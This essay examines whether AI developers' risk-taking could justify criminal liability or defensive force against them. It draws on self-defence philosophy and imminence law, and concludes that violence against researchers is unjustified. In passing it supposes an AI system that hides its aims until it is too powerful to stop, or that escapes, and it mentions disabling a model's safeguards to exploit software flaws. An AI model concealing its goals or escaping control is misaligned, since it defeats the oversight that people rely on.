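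Lifland thinks Amodei relies too much on action within the United States. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to agree on an international slowdown, resuming only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. Even then, he would go as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable. They disagree partly about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Lifland expects it to take many years, far longer than America's lead, so he doesn't think a domestic slowdown can make the risk very small.

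At best, the race argument justifies only a careful developer. If Anthropic's presence helps because it tests more thoroughly than its rivals, it loses that defence once it skips tests to keep up with them. The argument can therefore at most excuse a company from stopping while its rivals continue, and the company still has duties of precaution, disclosure and outside checking.

### Whether people who believe in the danger may build at all

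Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* gives a simpler answer in its title. Many people share this reaction. If an engineer said that her new bridge had a 10% chance of killing everyone in the city, few would ask what a rival engineer was planning. Häggström similarly considers it morally impermissible for companies to build ever more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees of safety.

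But a rule against building that applied only to people who believe in the danger would require Hubinger to resign, while allowing someone who shared LeCun's confidence to take over his job and run the same training. The work would be no safer and might well be less safe. The rule would also need a threshold, or any admitted chance of catastrophe would forbid the work.

A better rule is that nobody may build a system if the evidence indicates that its risk is intolerable, whatever they believe. This keeps the title's appeal without rewarding confidence. It also allows people who believe in the risk to build narrower systems, and to do safety research that doesn't make the dangerous systems more capable.

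### Criminal endangerment

Unlike most crimes involving death, endangerment can be prosecuted when no one has died. Under the Model Penal Code, a set of model laws that many American states have drawn on, it is a crime to recklessly do something that "places or may place" someone else in danger of death or serious injury. Being reckless means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. The Code presumes recklessness when someone knowingly points a gun at another person, whether or not they thought it was loaded, so the presumption would cover Smith and his empty pistol.

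In September 2026, several commentators called for using criminal law against AI executives. Juliette Kayyem (2026), a former homeland security official, named Altman, Musk and Amodei and wrote that the tools already exist to punish people who threaten "our right to stay alive". Baker compared the executives to drunk drivers, whom the police can arrest before they hit anyone. His examples are mostly about prosecuting companies after a disaster, but the comparison also supports prosecuting before one. Driving drunk is a crime even though a single journey has well under a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone.

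A prosecutor would find it hard to prove endangerment on the scale of mass death. The jury would have to find beyond reasonable doubt that the risk was substantial, after hearing one expert put it above 10% and another dismiss it. It would also have to find the risk unjustifiable, while the defence pointed to possible cures for cancer and to less careful rivals. The prosecutor would then have to show which executive made the decision, and that it departed grossly from normal conduct when most competitors behave in much the same way.

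Criminal liability would be easier to judge in smaller cases, especially when people have already been harmed. Florida has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a fatal university shooting in 2025. *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers* (Ramsden and Loring, 2026) reports that investigators are looking at allegations that the accused gunman asked ChatGPT about weapons, timing and location. Ballard Spahr (2026), an American law firm, suggests that a prosecutor could argue that deliberately disabling a powerful model's safeguards and setting it to exploit software flaws is reckless under computer-crime law. But the firm notes that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the break-in.

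Endangerment law could also punish candour. Because recklessness requires awareness of the risk, Hubinger's public estimate could become evidence against him or his employer. An executive who had never asked for an estimate would be safer, so companies would soon learn not to ask. The public reaction to honesty can already be harsh. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* treats Hubinger's post as a threat, although Hubinger was warning about a danger he works to reduce.

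Legislators could avoid both problems by following the example of drunk-driving law. Prosecutors don't have to prove how dangerous a particular journey was or what the driver believed, because the law sets a limit on blood alcohol. A law for frontier AI could similarly make it a crime to train a powerful model without a risk assessment, disable required safeguards or hide dangerous test results. It could also bar prosecutors from using honest risk estimates as evidence, so that a company would be safer telling the truth. Such a law would punish people only after a trial, and deserving punishment is different from losing the right not to be attacked.

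### What an individual employee is responsible for

Coxon also called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Suppose 5,000 people work for a company whose next system has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Divided equally, the expected deaths would come to 16,000 per employee. But this figure is a poor guide to what any one of them should do, because a canteen cook contributes much less to the risk than a pretraining researcher, and the company could replace either of them.

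In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams raised the problem of replacement with the example of George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons. A colleague offers him a job researching them and points out that if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the work with more zeal. If only consequences count, George should take the job. Williams thought this reasoning overlooked the importance of George himself doing work he believes to be deeply wrong. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that people who knowingly take part in a group's wrongdoing are accountable for what the group does, even if their own part made no difference.

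Kutz's view is more plausible for work that directly advances the danger. If a company is breaking its duties to the public, a researcher who knowingly makes its models more capable is doing something wrong, even if someone else would have done the same work a month later. The cook's work is too remote from the danger to be wrong in this way. A safety researcher falls in between, since the work may make each model less risky while also helping the company release it. Staying is easier to forgive when someone has few other options, such as when their visa depends on the job.

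Employees can also help without resigning, by signing a public statement, as more than 1,200 did in July, or by refusing a particular task. They may be the only people who can tell the public that a company is lying. When a commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic's six-week delay might be a normal gap between training runs, another replied that if the company were using it as cover for racing ahead, someone inside would blow the whistle. That is reassuring only if employees who discover such a deception are willing to report it.

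## Whether creating a risk makes a person liable to defensive force

A developer that breaks its duties wrongs the people it endangers, but that alone does not permit any of them to use force against its staff. People have a very strong right not to be killed or injured without special justification, and they do not lose that right just by behaving badly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes two common justifications for harming someone. One is that the target has forfeited the right not to be harmed. If a jealous man is trying to murder a colleague, she may kill him if nothing less will save her, and he has no right to complain, claim compensation or fight back. The other is that the harm is the lesser evil. Suppose an engineer diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track, where it kills a workman. Because the workman has not forfeited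 his right, the good achieved must be much greater than the harm, and many people think that victims in his position are owed compensation.

A person is liable to defensive harm if they have forfeited their right not to be harmed, so that harming them would not wrong them. McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, distinguishes liability from desert because, unlike liability, deserving to die gives others a reason to kill the person even when nobody else is in danger. Gardner and Tanguay-Renaud (2011), in *Desert and Avoidability in Self-Defense*, think McMahan's reasons for leaving desert out of the ethics of self-defence are not decisive.

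Liability to defensive harm differs from both guilt and tort liability. A court may punish a murderer who is no longer dangerous, but a neighbour who shot him would not be defending anyone. A company may owe damages for a burst pipe even though nobody may use force against its employees. Conversely, McMahan notes that a careful driver who injures a pedestrian without fault owes nothing in tort, yet he thinks the pedestrian could have used force to stop the car.

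### The conscientious driver

In McMahan's example, a driver keeps his car in good repair and always drives carefully. One day a freak event sends the car out of control towards a pedestrian, who will die unless she blows it up with the driver inside.

McMahan considers the driver liable even though he has done nothing blameworthy, because he chose to set "a couple of tons of steel rolling" for his own purposes, knowing that this carried a tiny risk to other people. Either the driver or the pedestrian has to die, and McMahan thinks it fairer that it be the one who took the risk. He admits that this difference between them is "of comparatively slight moral significance". If both could survive with injuries, the pedestrian might have to accept hers rather than kill him. A man about to make a call on a phone that a villain has secretly wired to a bomb is not liable, because he could not have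 foreseen any danger.

Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, agrees that the driver is liable to some harm, but not to being killed. On this view, how much harm people are liable to depends on how responsible they are for the threat, and a careful driver is only slightly responsible. The pedestrian may still kill him if she has to, because she is not liable to any harm and her death would be the greater evil.

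Burri (2020), in *Morally permissible risk imposition and liability to defensive harm*, doubts that responsibility for a permissible gamble can justify even this much. Suppose everyone in a society drives about equally often. The pedestrian can say that the driver chose to gamble, but she makes the same choice on other days, and only luck has put him behind the wheel of this car. Burri concludes that McMahan's reasoning works only if five conditions hold:

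- People have equal opportunities in life.
- They can reasonably avoid the risky activity.
- Everyone knows beforehand that those who take the risk will bear its costs.
- There is some independent reason for making them do so.
- The risks are not reciprocal.

These conditions are rarely all met. *Defensive Liability* (Burri 2021) suggests that people become liable only if they act impermissibly, given their evidence or their own beliefs, and then threaten unjustified harm. On this view, the careful driver is not liable. Nor are soldiers whom a regime has thoroughly deceived into shelling innocent villagers, though Burri accepts that this is counterintuitive.

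Jonathan Quong also thinks that the driver is not liable. On his moral status account, people become liable by treating others as if they lacked a right that they actually have. For example, a householder who has heard that a murderer is on the loose is liable if she takes aim at the murderer's innocent twin when he knocks on her door, mistaking him for the murderer, because she treats him as if he had lost his right to life. Quong thinks the driver does not treat anyone this way, because careful driving benefits almost everyone and pedestrians therefore have no right that other people refrain from it.

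The philosopher Helen Frowe objects that Quong weighs the risk of one journey against the benefits of all journeys. The benefits of buses and delivery vans, she argues, do not help justify a trip to the cinema. A surgeon may switch on a light that has a 1% chance of burning a stranger if a patient's life depends on it, but that does not entitle a man at home to impose the same risk by switching on his hall light. Frowe would let people impose small risks on others for their own benefit if they are willing to bear the consequences themselves. The driver may therefore go to the cinema, but if his car goes out of control, he may not stop the pedestrian from defending herself.

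| Account | What makes someone liable | The careful driver | The mistaken householder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson | Being about to cause unjustified harm, even without acting | Liable | Liable |
| McMahan | Responsibility for an unjust threat that was foreseeable | Liable | Probably liable |
| Bazargan | The same, with the harm limited by the degree of responsibility | Liable to less than death | Liable to less than death, but to more than the driver |
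| Quong | Treating someone as lacking a right they have | Not liable | Liable |
| Burri | Acting impermissibly on one's evidence or beliefs, and threatening unjustified harm | Not liable | Not liable |

### When the harm may never happen

In both cases in the table, someone is about to kill an innocent person. None of these accounts allows the pedestrian to blow up the car as it leaves the garage, although the driver is already imposing a risk on her. If ten million drivers each make a careful journey with a one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone, on average one person will die. If imposing that risk were enough for liability, all ten million drivers would be liable, though nearly all of them would arrive safely.

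McMahan compares two careful drivers, one of whom loses control and is about to hit the other. Both chose to impose the same risk, but most people think that only the driver whose car is out of control is liable to defensive force. McMahan concludes that a person who imposes a risk is liable only if they are also causally responsible for an actual threat of unjust harm.

A developer's critics could reply that defenders are never certain what will happen, since an attacker may miss or change his mind. In the Russian roulette case, a bystander could surely have used force to stop Shooter even though Target was likely to survive.

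McMahan goes further in the later *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*. He imagines a patient who will be temporarily paralysed in a week. An old enemy has told the patient that he will kill him then, and has written detailed plans in a diary. The police do not believe the patient, and he has nowhere else to go. McMahan thinks the enemy is already liable, because he is responsible for greatly increasing the patient's risk of death. On his view, a person can sometimes become liable by wrongfully raising a risk, before any attack has begun.

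That example depends on a single enemy, a definite plan to kill, reliable evidence and the failure of every other kind of protection. McMahan thinks the evidence in real cases is almost never strong enough, especially when the danger comes from a large organisation whose members have different aims. So even if his argument is right, it offers little support for force against people who work on AI. The argument also conflicts with the usual imminence requirement, which allows defensive force only when an attack is under way or about to begin.

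### A reckless developer

The case for liability is strongest if the developer has no excuse. Imagine executives who believe, on good evidence, that their next training run has a 10% chance of killing everyone. They hide the test results, reject a safer way to get the same benefits, and go ahead because they expect to become rich.

These executives have none of the careful driver's defences. They are culpable, and they act impermissibly on both their evidence and their beliefs, as Burri requires. Quong's argument about driving does not help them, since the risk they impose is not a tiny one that benefits everyone. Frowe's condition also counts against them, because no company could bear the cost of mass death. Some of Burri's five conditions fit them better than they fit drivers, since executives can easily avoid training such a model and the bus driver in Nairobi imposes no comparable risk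 on them.

Bad conduct is only part of what makes a person liable to defensive force. The person must also be connected in the right way to a threat, and force against them must be able to avert it. Shooter is one person holding one gun, and taking it from her ends the danger. A training run may seem to be the same kind of case with many more potential victims, but it differs in several ways. These differences matter even more for real developers, whose conduct is rarely so clear-cut.

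### Thousands of contributors

A frontier model is the work of thousands of people, including researchers, chip designers, investors and data centre staff. Even a small contribution may be enough to make a person liable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which a man is drowning his victim in a bathtub and pays 110 helpers to pour in a litre of water each. A hundred litres are enough to kill, so no single helper makes a difference. Yet it seems the victim may kill a helper if there is no other way to escape.

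This is plausible because the victim is already drowning, the helpers know what the water is for, and, by stipulation, killing one of them will save her. By contrast, an engineer who makes a training run more efficient is trying to build a useful product, which may never kill anyone, and the work will continue without the engineer.

Soldiers are a closer comparison to AI staff, because they belong to an organisation that may do something terrible later. McMahan discusses soldiers whose government is secretly planning an unjust war. Conscripts who know nothing of the plan bear very little responsibility for the threat, and those who will have left the army before the war starts seem to bear none. AI staff change jobs often, and many who work on today's models will have left before anyone builds the system critics fear. Bazargan holds that people who are only slightly responsible for a threat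 are not liable to lethal force, even when the threat is real.

Someone might avoid the question of causation by appealing to complicity. Suppose a gang of bank robbers is about to kill a witness, and its lookout has fallen asleep. He contributes nothing to the threat, but Bazargan has argued elsewhere that he can still be liable because he joined the robbery intending to do his part. This extends Christopher Kutz's idea that people are accountable for what their group does. But in this example, the robbers have a gun pointed at the witness, and shooting the lookout will make them run away. Employees who join a company to build software have not joined a plan to kill anyone. If the company is reckless, they may share the blame, as Kutz would say, without being liable to attack.

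### Other people's choices

A catastrophe would usually require further decisions by other people after a researcher's work was finished, and each of them could still choose differently. Managers would have to release the model, or keep running it after warning signs. Terrorists might have to misuse it, or a government might have to ignore what inspectors told it.

McMahan thinks a person can be liable to defensive force even when the harm depends on someone else's later choice. He imagines an official who writes dishonest legal arguments so that interrogators can torture suspects. An innocent woman about to be tortured can't reach the torturer, but she could prevent the torture by harming the official. McMahan thinks the official is liable. A murderer's mother is not liable, even though her son would not exist without her, because having a child does not cause the child's later crimes in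 the right way.

McMahan does not say exactly what the right way is, so it could be hard to tell whether some contributors to AI are liable. An executive who knowingly sold a weapon-making model to terrorists would resemble the official much more than the mother. But even the official's case depends on a torture session that is about to start and that harming him will prevent. Most AI research is further removed from any killing than his legal arguments are from the torture, and nobody knows which research, if any, will lead to a killing.

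### Sincere disagreement

The imaginary executives know they are taking an unjustified gamble, whereas many real developers think the risk is negligible or that their own work reduces it. The developers may be wrong, but a person who makes a reasonable mistake is much less culpable than someone who doesn't care.

A safety researcher who joins a developer to reduce the danger is rather like an ambulance driver, who imposes risks on pedestrians to save lives. McMahan thinks an ambulance driver who loses control is probably liable to defensive force too, because he can find no clear line between driving an ambulance and taking a sick dog to the vet. Many people will find this hard to accept. But the argument applies only once the ambulance is about to hit someone.

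Quong's view does not cover developers who are careless about the facts. A company that wrongly concludes its model is harmless has misjudged the danger, but it has not assumed that anyone lacks rights. David Clark argued in 2026 that such mistakes can also make people liable, and this seems right. If a careless company's machine were about to crush someone, it would be odd to protect the operator from defensive force merely because he had thought the room was empty. But Clark's argument is about which mistakes can make someone liable, and it does not remove the need for an actual threat.

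A person who attacked a researcher in the belief that this would save humanity would be like the householder who aims at the innocent twin, but with far less excuse, because she had a warning about a killer and a man with the killer's face at her door, while the attacker would have a disputed forecast. Since the researcher is not liable, the attacker would be threatening unjust harm. On every account in the table, the attacker could be liable to defensive force, and others could use necessary and proportionate force to protect the researcher.

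### No threat that harming one person would remove

Taking Shooter's gun saves Target, but harming a researcher would not remove the danger from AI. The company would still have the model's weights and thousands of other staff, and its competitors would carry on. Bazargan holds that this alone rules out liability, because people are liable to a harm only if imposing it is necessary to achieve a particular good.

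Some philosophers disagree about whether a person can be liable to defensive force that wouldn't prevent any harm. Suppose a poisoner has already given his victim a fatal dose, and there is no antidote. On one view, he is still liable to be killed because of what he has done, even though killing him can't save anyone. Those who hold this view can still say that killing him would be wrong because it would be pointless. Both sides therefore reject pointless force, but they disagree about whether it wrongs the person it harms.

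An attacker who gives up on forfeiture cannot justify the killing as the lesser evil just because eight billion lives are at stake. The engineer who diverts the trolley knows that this will save five people, but nobody has comparable evidence that killing a researcher would save anyone. The killing might change nothing, or it might make AI more dangerous by driving the work into secrecy and discrediting people who campaign for stricter rules. The researcher, like the workman on the side track, still has a right to life, and an unsupported guess is not enough to override it, however many lives it concerns.

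### Responses that do not depend on liability

A court can punish a drunk driver who got home without hitting anyone, but a neighbour may not shoot him because he might drive drunk again next week.

Reckless developers are also open to blame, regulation and legal penalties, none of which requires proof that they were about to kill a particular person. A regulator that halts a training run need not decide which of a company's 5,000 employees would have caused a disaster, and it can let work resume if the danger turns out to be smaller than it feared.

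## Why a diffuse and uncertain threat fails the imminence condition

Self-defence traditionally requires an imminent attack, one that is under way or about to begin. A private person who wants to use force therefore has to wait much longer than a regulator, who can halt a training run years before it could hurt anyone. People who fear frontier AI usually expect a catastrophe at an unknown date rather than an imminent attack, and they think today's work makes that catastrophe more likely.

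In FindLaw's *How Would the Bush Administration's Claims of Self-Defense* (2002), George Fletcher, a scholar of criminal law, illustrates the rule with the example of a loan shark. A debtor who kills the loan shark for threatening to kill him in two weeks will not win in court, but he may win if the loan shark comes to his house, points a gun at him and tells him to say his prayers.

### How the law defines imminence

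Kimberly Ferzan's *Defending Imminence* (2004) explains that in traditional American law, a threat is imminent if it will happen "immediately" or "at once". The Model Penal Code instead requires the defender to believe that force is "immediately necessary" for protection against unlawful force "on the present occasion". Under this wording the need to act has to be immediate, so a defender might act before the attack is close. But states that adopted the wording have mostly kept a strict time limit. An Arizona court, for example, found too little evidence of immediate danger in the case of an abused daughter who had killed her father in his sleep.

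The best-known definition of imminence in conflicts between states comes from a dispute that began in 1837, when British forces attacked the Caroline, an American steamer that was helping rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The United Nations Charter now allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". International lawyers disagree about whether a state may still strike first, but those who would allow it generally keep Webster's standard.

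The imminence condition requires the attack to be imminent, but the harm can come later. In *Self-Defense and Imminence*, Uwe Steinhoff (2015) imagines someone about to fire a painless ray gun that will kill its target in ten years. The target may use force now because the attack is about to happen. So even if an AI catastrophe may be years away, whether the condition is met depends on whether anyone is attacking or about to attack.

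### Why the attack has to be imminent

Many legal scholars think imminence matters only as a sign that force is necessary. A victim who is seconds from death has no other option, whereas someone with two weeks' warning can usually leave town or call the police. Paul Robinson, for example, concludes that if waiting would make defence impossible, the victim may act "as early as is required to defend himself effectively". On this view, a long wait before an attack is evidence that force is unnecessary, but stronger evidence that force is necessary can outweigh it.

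Ferzan objects to allowing people to act as early as effective defence requires, because they can need to kill someone who has done nothing to them. Suppose a man is having an affair with the wife of a jealous friend. Both men carry guns, and the friend draws much faster. The man reasonably believes that his friend will find out and kill him, and that by then it will be too late to fight back. Under this rule, he may shoot his friend today, before the friend knows about the affair.

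Robinson could answer that the friend isn't yet threatening anyone, and his own theory requires an aggressor. Ferzan thinks this answer gives up the main point, since the defender's need is then not enough to justify killing. In her view, self-defence is a response to aggression, and imminence marks the act that begins the aggression. A plan or a hostile wish doesn't count, because people often drop their plans. Without such an act, killing someone to stay alive is more like the case of Dudley and Stephens, shipwrecked sailors who killed and ate a dying cabin boy in 1884. They may have needed to kill him to survive, but he was no threat to them.

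It can be hard to say when aggression begins. Ferzan discusses two hikers crossing a desert, both almost out of water. One has already tried to kill the other, who now has a sprained ankle. As he passes his injured rival, he holds up a box of rat poison and vows to poison the next water hole. Ferzan thinks the injured hiker may kill him immediately, although the poisoning is still some way off, and she admits that a strict imminence rule is sometimes too restrictive. Her theory therefore relies partly on judgement. But the man with the poison has done much more than pose a danger, since he has made earlier attempts, announced his purpose and obtained the poison.

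Steinhoff keeps the strict rule and adds a separate justification for emergencies, based on German law. A defender facing an imminent attack need not accept any extra danger to spare the attacker. She may shoot if a gun is certain to save her and a taser would save her only 99% of the time. If the threat is not imminent, she may have to choose the milder option even though it is less safe, and weigh the harm on each side more carefully.

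Suppose Dave plans to murder you in two weeks, buys a gun for the purpose and goes to bed. Killing him in his sleep would almost certainly save you, and locking him up until the police arrive would work nine times out of ten. Steinhoff thinks you would have to accept some added risk to spare his life, though perhaps not as much as 10%. He also thinks that if Dave woke up and saw you aiming at him, Dave would be allowed to fight back. The standard commentaries on German law disagree with Steinhoff on this last point.

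The reason for treating Dave more gently than a gunman is to protect innocent people who are mistaken for murderers. Someone with a plan for next month is much more likely to stop than someone who is already drawing a gun, and there is time to check the facts. Protecting the innocent seems to explain better than Robinson's account why the rule should be strict even though following it is occasionally wrong, because the person deciding whether a case is exceptional is frightened and may be wrong.

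### A hostage and a sleeping husband

Robinson's best example for dropping the imminence rule is a kidnapper who tells his captive that he will kill him in a week. The kidnapper brings food each morning, giving the captive a chance to kill him and escape. Hardly anyone thinks the captive must wait until the kidnapper is standing over him with a knife. Robinson even worries that the Model Penal Code is too strict, because it might make the captive wait until the last morning.

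Ferzan and Steinhoff agree that the captive may act at once, but they deny that this is an exception. They argue that the kidnapping is already an attack, which continues for as long as the captive can't leave. Jeff McMahan replies that a brief captivity alone would not justify killing, so the planned murder must be part of the justification. He has a point, since killing a kidnapper who was about to release his captive unharmed would be much harder to defend. Steinhoff accepts that the plan makes the attack more serious, but he denies that the plan would justify the same force without an ongoing attack.

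Judy Norman's case is harder. She married at fourteen, and her husband abused her for about twenty years. He burned her with cigarettes, forced her into prostitution and made her eat pet food from a bowl. When she ran away, he found her and beat her. In June 1985, after two days of worsening violence, she took a pistol from her mother's house and shot him in the head while he slept. The state charged her with first-degree murder, and the jury convicted her of voluntary manslaughter, according to Mitchell's opinion for the North Carolina Supreme Court in *State v. Norman* (1989).

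A lower court held that the jury should have been allowed to consider self-defence and ordered a new trial, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision. It found no evidence that Norman reasonably believed she faced imminent death or great bodily harm. According to *Women and the Law*, the court feared that a different ruling would make "opportune homicide" lawful on the basis of "mere subjective predictions" of future assaults. The dissent in *State v. Norman* called this fear unsubstantiated and denied that Norman was asking for any change in the law.

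Robinson's approach would have let the jury decide whether Norman had any other way to survive, but it would not have guaranteed an acquittal. Ferzan thinks that if Norman couldn't leave, she was a hostage and could use deadly force for that reason, whether or not her husband ever meant to kill her. On Steinhoff's theory, captivity would likewise count as a continuing attack. If she could have left, Steinhoff's emergency justification might still have applied, but she would have had to consider milder but riskier ways of protecting herself.

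*While Dangers Gather* instead proposes applying the imminence rule less rigidly. It argues that many courts look only at the moment of the killing and should consider a longer period. This argument is persuasive for violence that pauses and resumes. Steinhoff similarly says that gangsters who stop for tea between volleys are still attacking the house they have surrounded.

Under each of these approaches, the imminence rule is still harsh on some defendants. Nelda Lane, a Texan, had already left her husband when he phoned and said he would hunt her down and kill her and their daughter. He had told friends much the same. She paced all night, then drove eight miles to the house and shot him while he slept. An appeals court upheld her murder conviction. Her fear was well founded, and experience gave her little reason to trust a restraining order. But she had got away, so she is hard to describe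 as a hostage.

### How AI development differs from an attack

Norman and Lane each faced a violent man who had threatened to kill them. AI developers have threatened nobody, and their work differs from an attack in several other ways. Which of these differences are decisive depends on the purpose of the imminence condition.

No attack is under way, and AI research isn't a pause between attacks, because there has been no earlier attack. On Ferzan's and Steinhoff's accounts, this defeats a claim of self-defence, while on Robinson's it is only strong evidence that force is unnecessary.

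Developers also don't intend to harm anyone, but this difference is less decisive than it seems. In one of Steinhoff's examples, a villain will kill Albert unless Albert plays Russian roulette with you as the target, using a gun with one of its ten chambers loaded. Albert may hope the chamber is empty, but you may still kill him if nothing else will stop him from pulling the trigger. He intends to do something that he knows could kill you immediately. Ferzan leaves open whether people may defend themselves against a blameless aggressor.

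The same example shows that uncertainty doesn't rule out self-defence. Albert's gun has a 10% chance of killing you, which is close to Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade. A critic could therefore say that a reckless developer is like Albert pointing his gun at eight billion people.

Steinhoff's next example helps show why this is wrong. Benjamin needs a brain implant to stay alive. If he ever intends to murder someone, however briefly, the implant beeps, and there is then a 10% chance that it will make him kill somebody a few weeks later. It beeps, and the only way to remove the risk is to kill him now. Steinhoff thinks this would be unjustified, although the probability is the same as with Albert. Albert is about to pull a trigger, whereas Benjamin has only had a murderous intention and will most likely never hurt anybody. An AI engineer has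 not had even that intention, and nobody can reliably estimate how much one engineer's work adds to the danger.

After an engineer's work is done, other people can still change what happens, whereas nobody can once Albert fires. A model might escape without anyone deciding to release it, but people could then act against the model itself. The escape would not make an engineer's work from last year an attack in progress. A machine with a button that killed everyone one time in ten would be much more like Albert's gun, but there is no good evidence that any actual training run is such a machine.

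Finally, no single person poses the threat. This doesn't always rule out self-defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a prisoner facing a firing squad of five, only one of whom has real bullets, and none of them knows which. If killing any one of them would scare off the rest, it seems that the prisoner may do so, despite a four-in-five chance that the man he kills could not have hurt him. But the squad is about to fire, and killing one man will end the attack, whereas harming one AI researcher would not end the threat from AI.

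Dividing the industry's risk among its employees also doesn't show that each of them personally poses a threat. Steinhoff imagines that, by coincidence, one in ten people who wear a certain T-shirt commit murder. Putting on the shirt would not make a tourist a legitimate target.

| Feature of AI development | Imminence as a sign of necessity (Robinson) | Imminence as the start of aggression (Ferzan) | Imminence as the border between two justifications (Steinhoff) |
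|---|---|---|---|
| No attack is under way | Evidence against force, but not decisive | Rules out self-defence | Rules out self-defence and leaves only the stricter emergency justification |
| No harm is intended | Not decisive | Makes aggression harder to establish | Makes an attack harder to establish |
| The harm is uncertain | Makes it harder to show that force is necessary | Not decisive | Not decisive against an attack, but a strong objection in an emergency |
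| People can still change course | Defeats the claim if milder means could work | Suggests that aggression has not begun | Usually defeats the emergency claim |
| No one person carries the threat | Defeats the claim if harming one person would not avert the danger | Makes force unnecessary as well | Defeats the emergency claim for the same reason |

### Why the size of the stake does not help

A critic could accept all this and reply that Benjamin endangers one person while AI endangers everyone. Hundreds of millions of expected deaths would then seem to outweigh one engineer's life.

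Expected deaths are a good measure of how urgently society should reduce a risk, but they can't show that someone is attacking. Steinhoff makes this point about armies. One soldier asleep in a forest 30 km away is not attacking you, and neither are thousands of sleeping soldiers, however many people they could kill in the morning. Once there is an attack, higher stakes can justify more force against it.

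If expected deaths alone could justify force, they would justify far too much. Anyone who suspected a one-in-a-million chance of extinction could defend killing thousands of people to remove it. If they also counted future generations, they could defend the killing at much lower probabilities. This is the same problem as Pascal's mugging, except that the sacrifice is other people's lives rather than one's own money.

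Ferzan treats the argument that killing now would reduce killing overall as an attempt to override people's rights, not as self-defence. She thinks the standard for overriding rights should be very high, and a high estimate of AI risk is not evidence that a killing would save anyone.

### When waiting may mean waiting too long

The strongest objection to the imminence condition is that it may forbid defence at every moment when defence could work. Suppose an AI system hides its aims until it is too powerful to stop. It would not be attacking anyone while people could still stop it, so if eight billion people had to wait for an attack before defending themselves, they would die. Ferzan accepts that some threats turn into harm with no stage in between at which anyone could intervene, but she still denies that the potential victims have a right to strike early.

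The hostage case doesn't support the objection, even though the hostage too may have to act before the knife comes out. He is already a captive, and his kidnapper has told him what will happen and when, so he doesn't have to rely on a forecast. One man is responsible for the danger, killing him ends it, and neither the police nor a court can intervene in time. If the kidnapper were instead a stranger across town who, according to some experts, might build something dangerous in the next ten years, the case would be a poor argument for early force.

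Even if someone must act early, it doesn't follow that anyone may use violence early. Governments can inspect a laboratory or order a company to stop without waiting for an attack. Fletcher thinks individuals have a right to use force because an imminent attack leaves the police no time to intervene. A danger that develops over years gives public institutions plenty of time. They may waste it, but a government that chooses a policy someone considers reckless still had the chance to act, unlike a police force that can't arrive before the shooting starts.

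Letting individuals act on such reasoning would also have terrible results, because the permission would extend to people who are wrong. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, started up in 2008, some people feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They could have argued that it would be too late to act once the machine was running. Anyone who sincerely believes that a vaccine, a genetically modified crop or a new nuclear policy will end in disaster could make the same argument.

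People on opposite sides of the AI debate could also use this argument. Someone who thinks superintelligence would prevent most deaths could see campaigners for a pause as the real threat. Someone else might fear that an authoritarian government will build it first, and blame whoever slows its rivals. Each could say that waiting is too dangerous. An engineer who learned that a stranger reasoned this way could even claim a right to strike the stranger first.

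Defenders of Robinson's approach can reply that the law would still require the attacker's belief to be reasonable, and that a court could check it. This would help to punish people who acted on wild theories. But the check would come only after a mistaken attacker had killed someone who would never have hurt anybody. When experts disagree as widely as they do about AI, many people could think their own fears reasonable.

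### The dispute over preventive war

Governments have already acted on the argument that waiting is too dangerous. The American National Security Strategy of 2002 proposed to adapt the idea of an imminent threat to terrorists and hostile states with weapons of mass destruction. It argued that the risk of inaction grows with the threat, and it supported acting even when the time and place of an attack remained uncertain. The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, partly on this basis, and found no stockpiles of the weapons it had feared.

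A government with large intelligence services was badly wrong about Iraq's weapons, a danger it had studied for years. A private person acting on published forecasts of AI risk would know much less. Ferzan thinks the Iraq war would not have been self-defence even if Iraq had possessed the weapons, because Iraq had not begun any aggression against the United States. The case against using force on AI developers is even stronger, because Saddam Hussein's government had invaded a neighbour and used chemical weapons, while AI developers have no such record of violence.

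Reactions to two Israeli attacks show where many states have drawn the line on striking first. Most states did not condemn Israel for attacking Egypt in 1967, after Egypt had closed a strait to Israeli ships, massed troops on the border and made threats. But the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. Some members thought only an actual armed attack could justify force. Others would have accepted force against an imminent attack, but didn't think Israel faced one. Fletcher also considers the Egyptian threat imminent and the reactor only a potential threat. A research programme that might one day produce something deadly is much more like the reactor than the massed troops.

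Critics of preventive war also worry that both sides could claim the same right. Ferzan notes that if weapons and mutual dislike were enough, India and Pakistan could each attack the other in self-defence. The philosopher David Luban adds that allowing preventive war would make war "too ordinary", because states would fight over decisions they make all the time, such as which weapons to develop or where to station troops. Allowing violence over AI research would cause the same problem inside a country, because people constantly disagree about which policies will get others killed.

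These are good reasons to keep a strict imminence rule, but someone who agrees with Robinson may still see it as a rule of thumb. If imminence is only a sign that force is necessary, the absence of an attack doesn't by itself rule out violence against AI developers. The case against violence then also depends on whether force would avert the danger and whether anything less harmful could.

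## Necessity, the chance of success, and who may use force

Even if one agrees with Robinson and drops the imminence condition, violence against AI developers would still have to be necessary, proportionate and reasonably likely to succeed. These conditions limit force even against people who are liable to it, so they protect reckless executives who hide test results as well as ordinary engineers.

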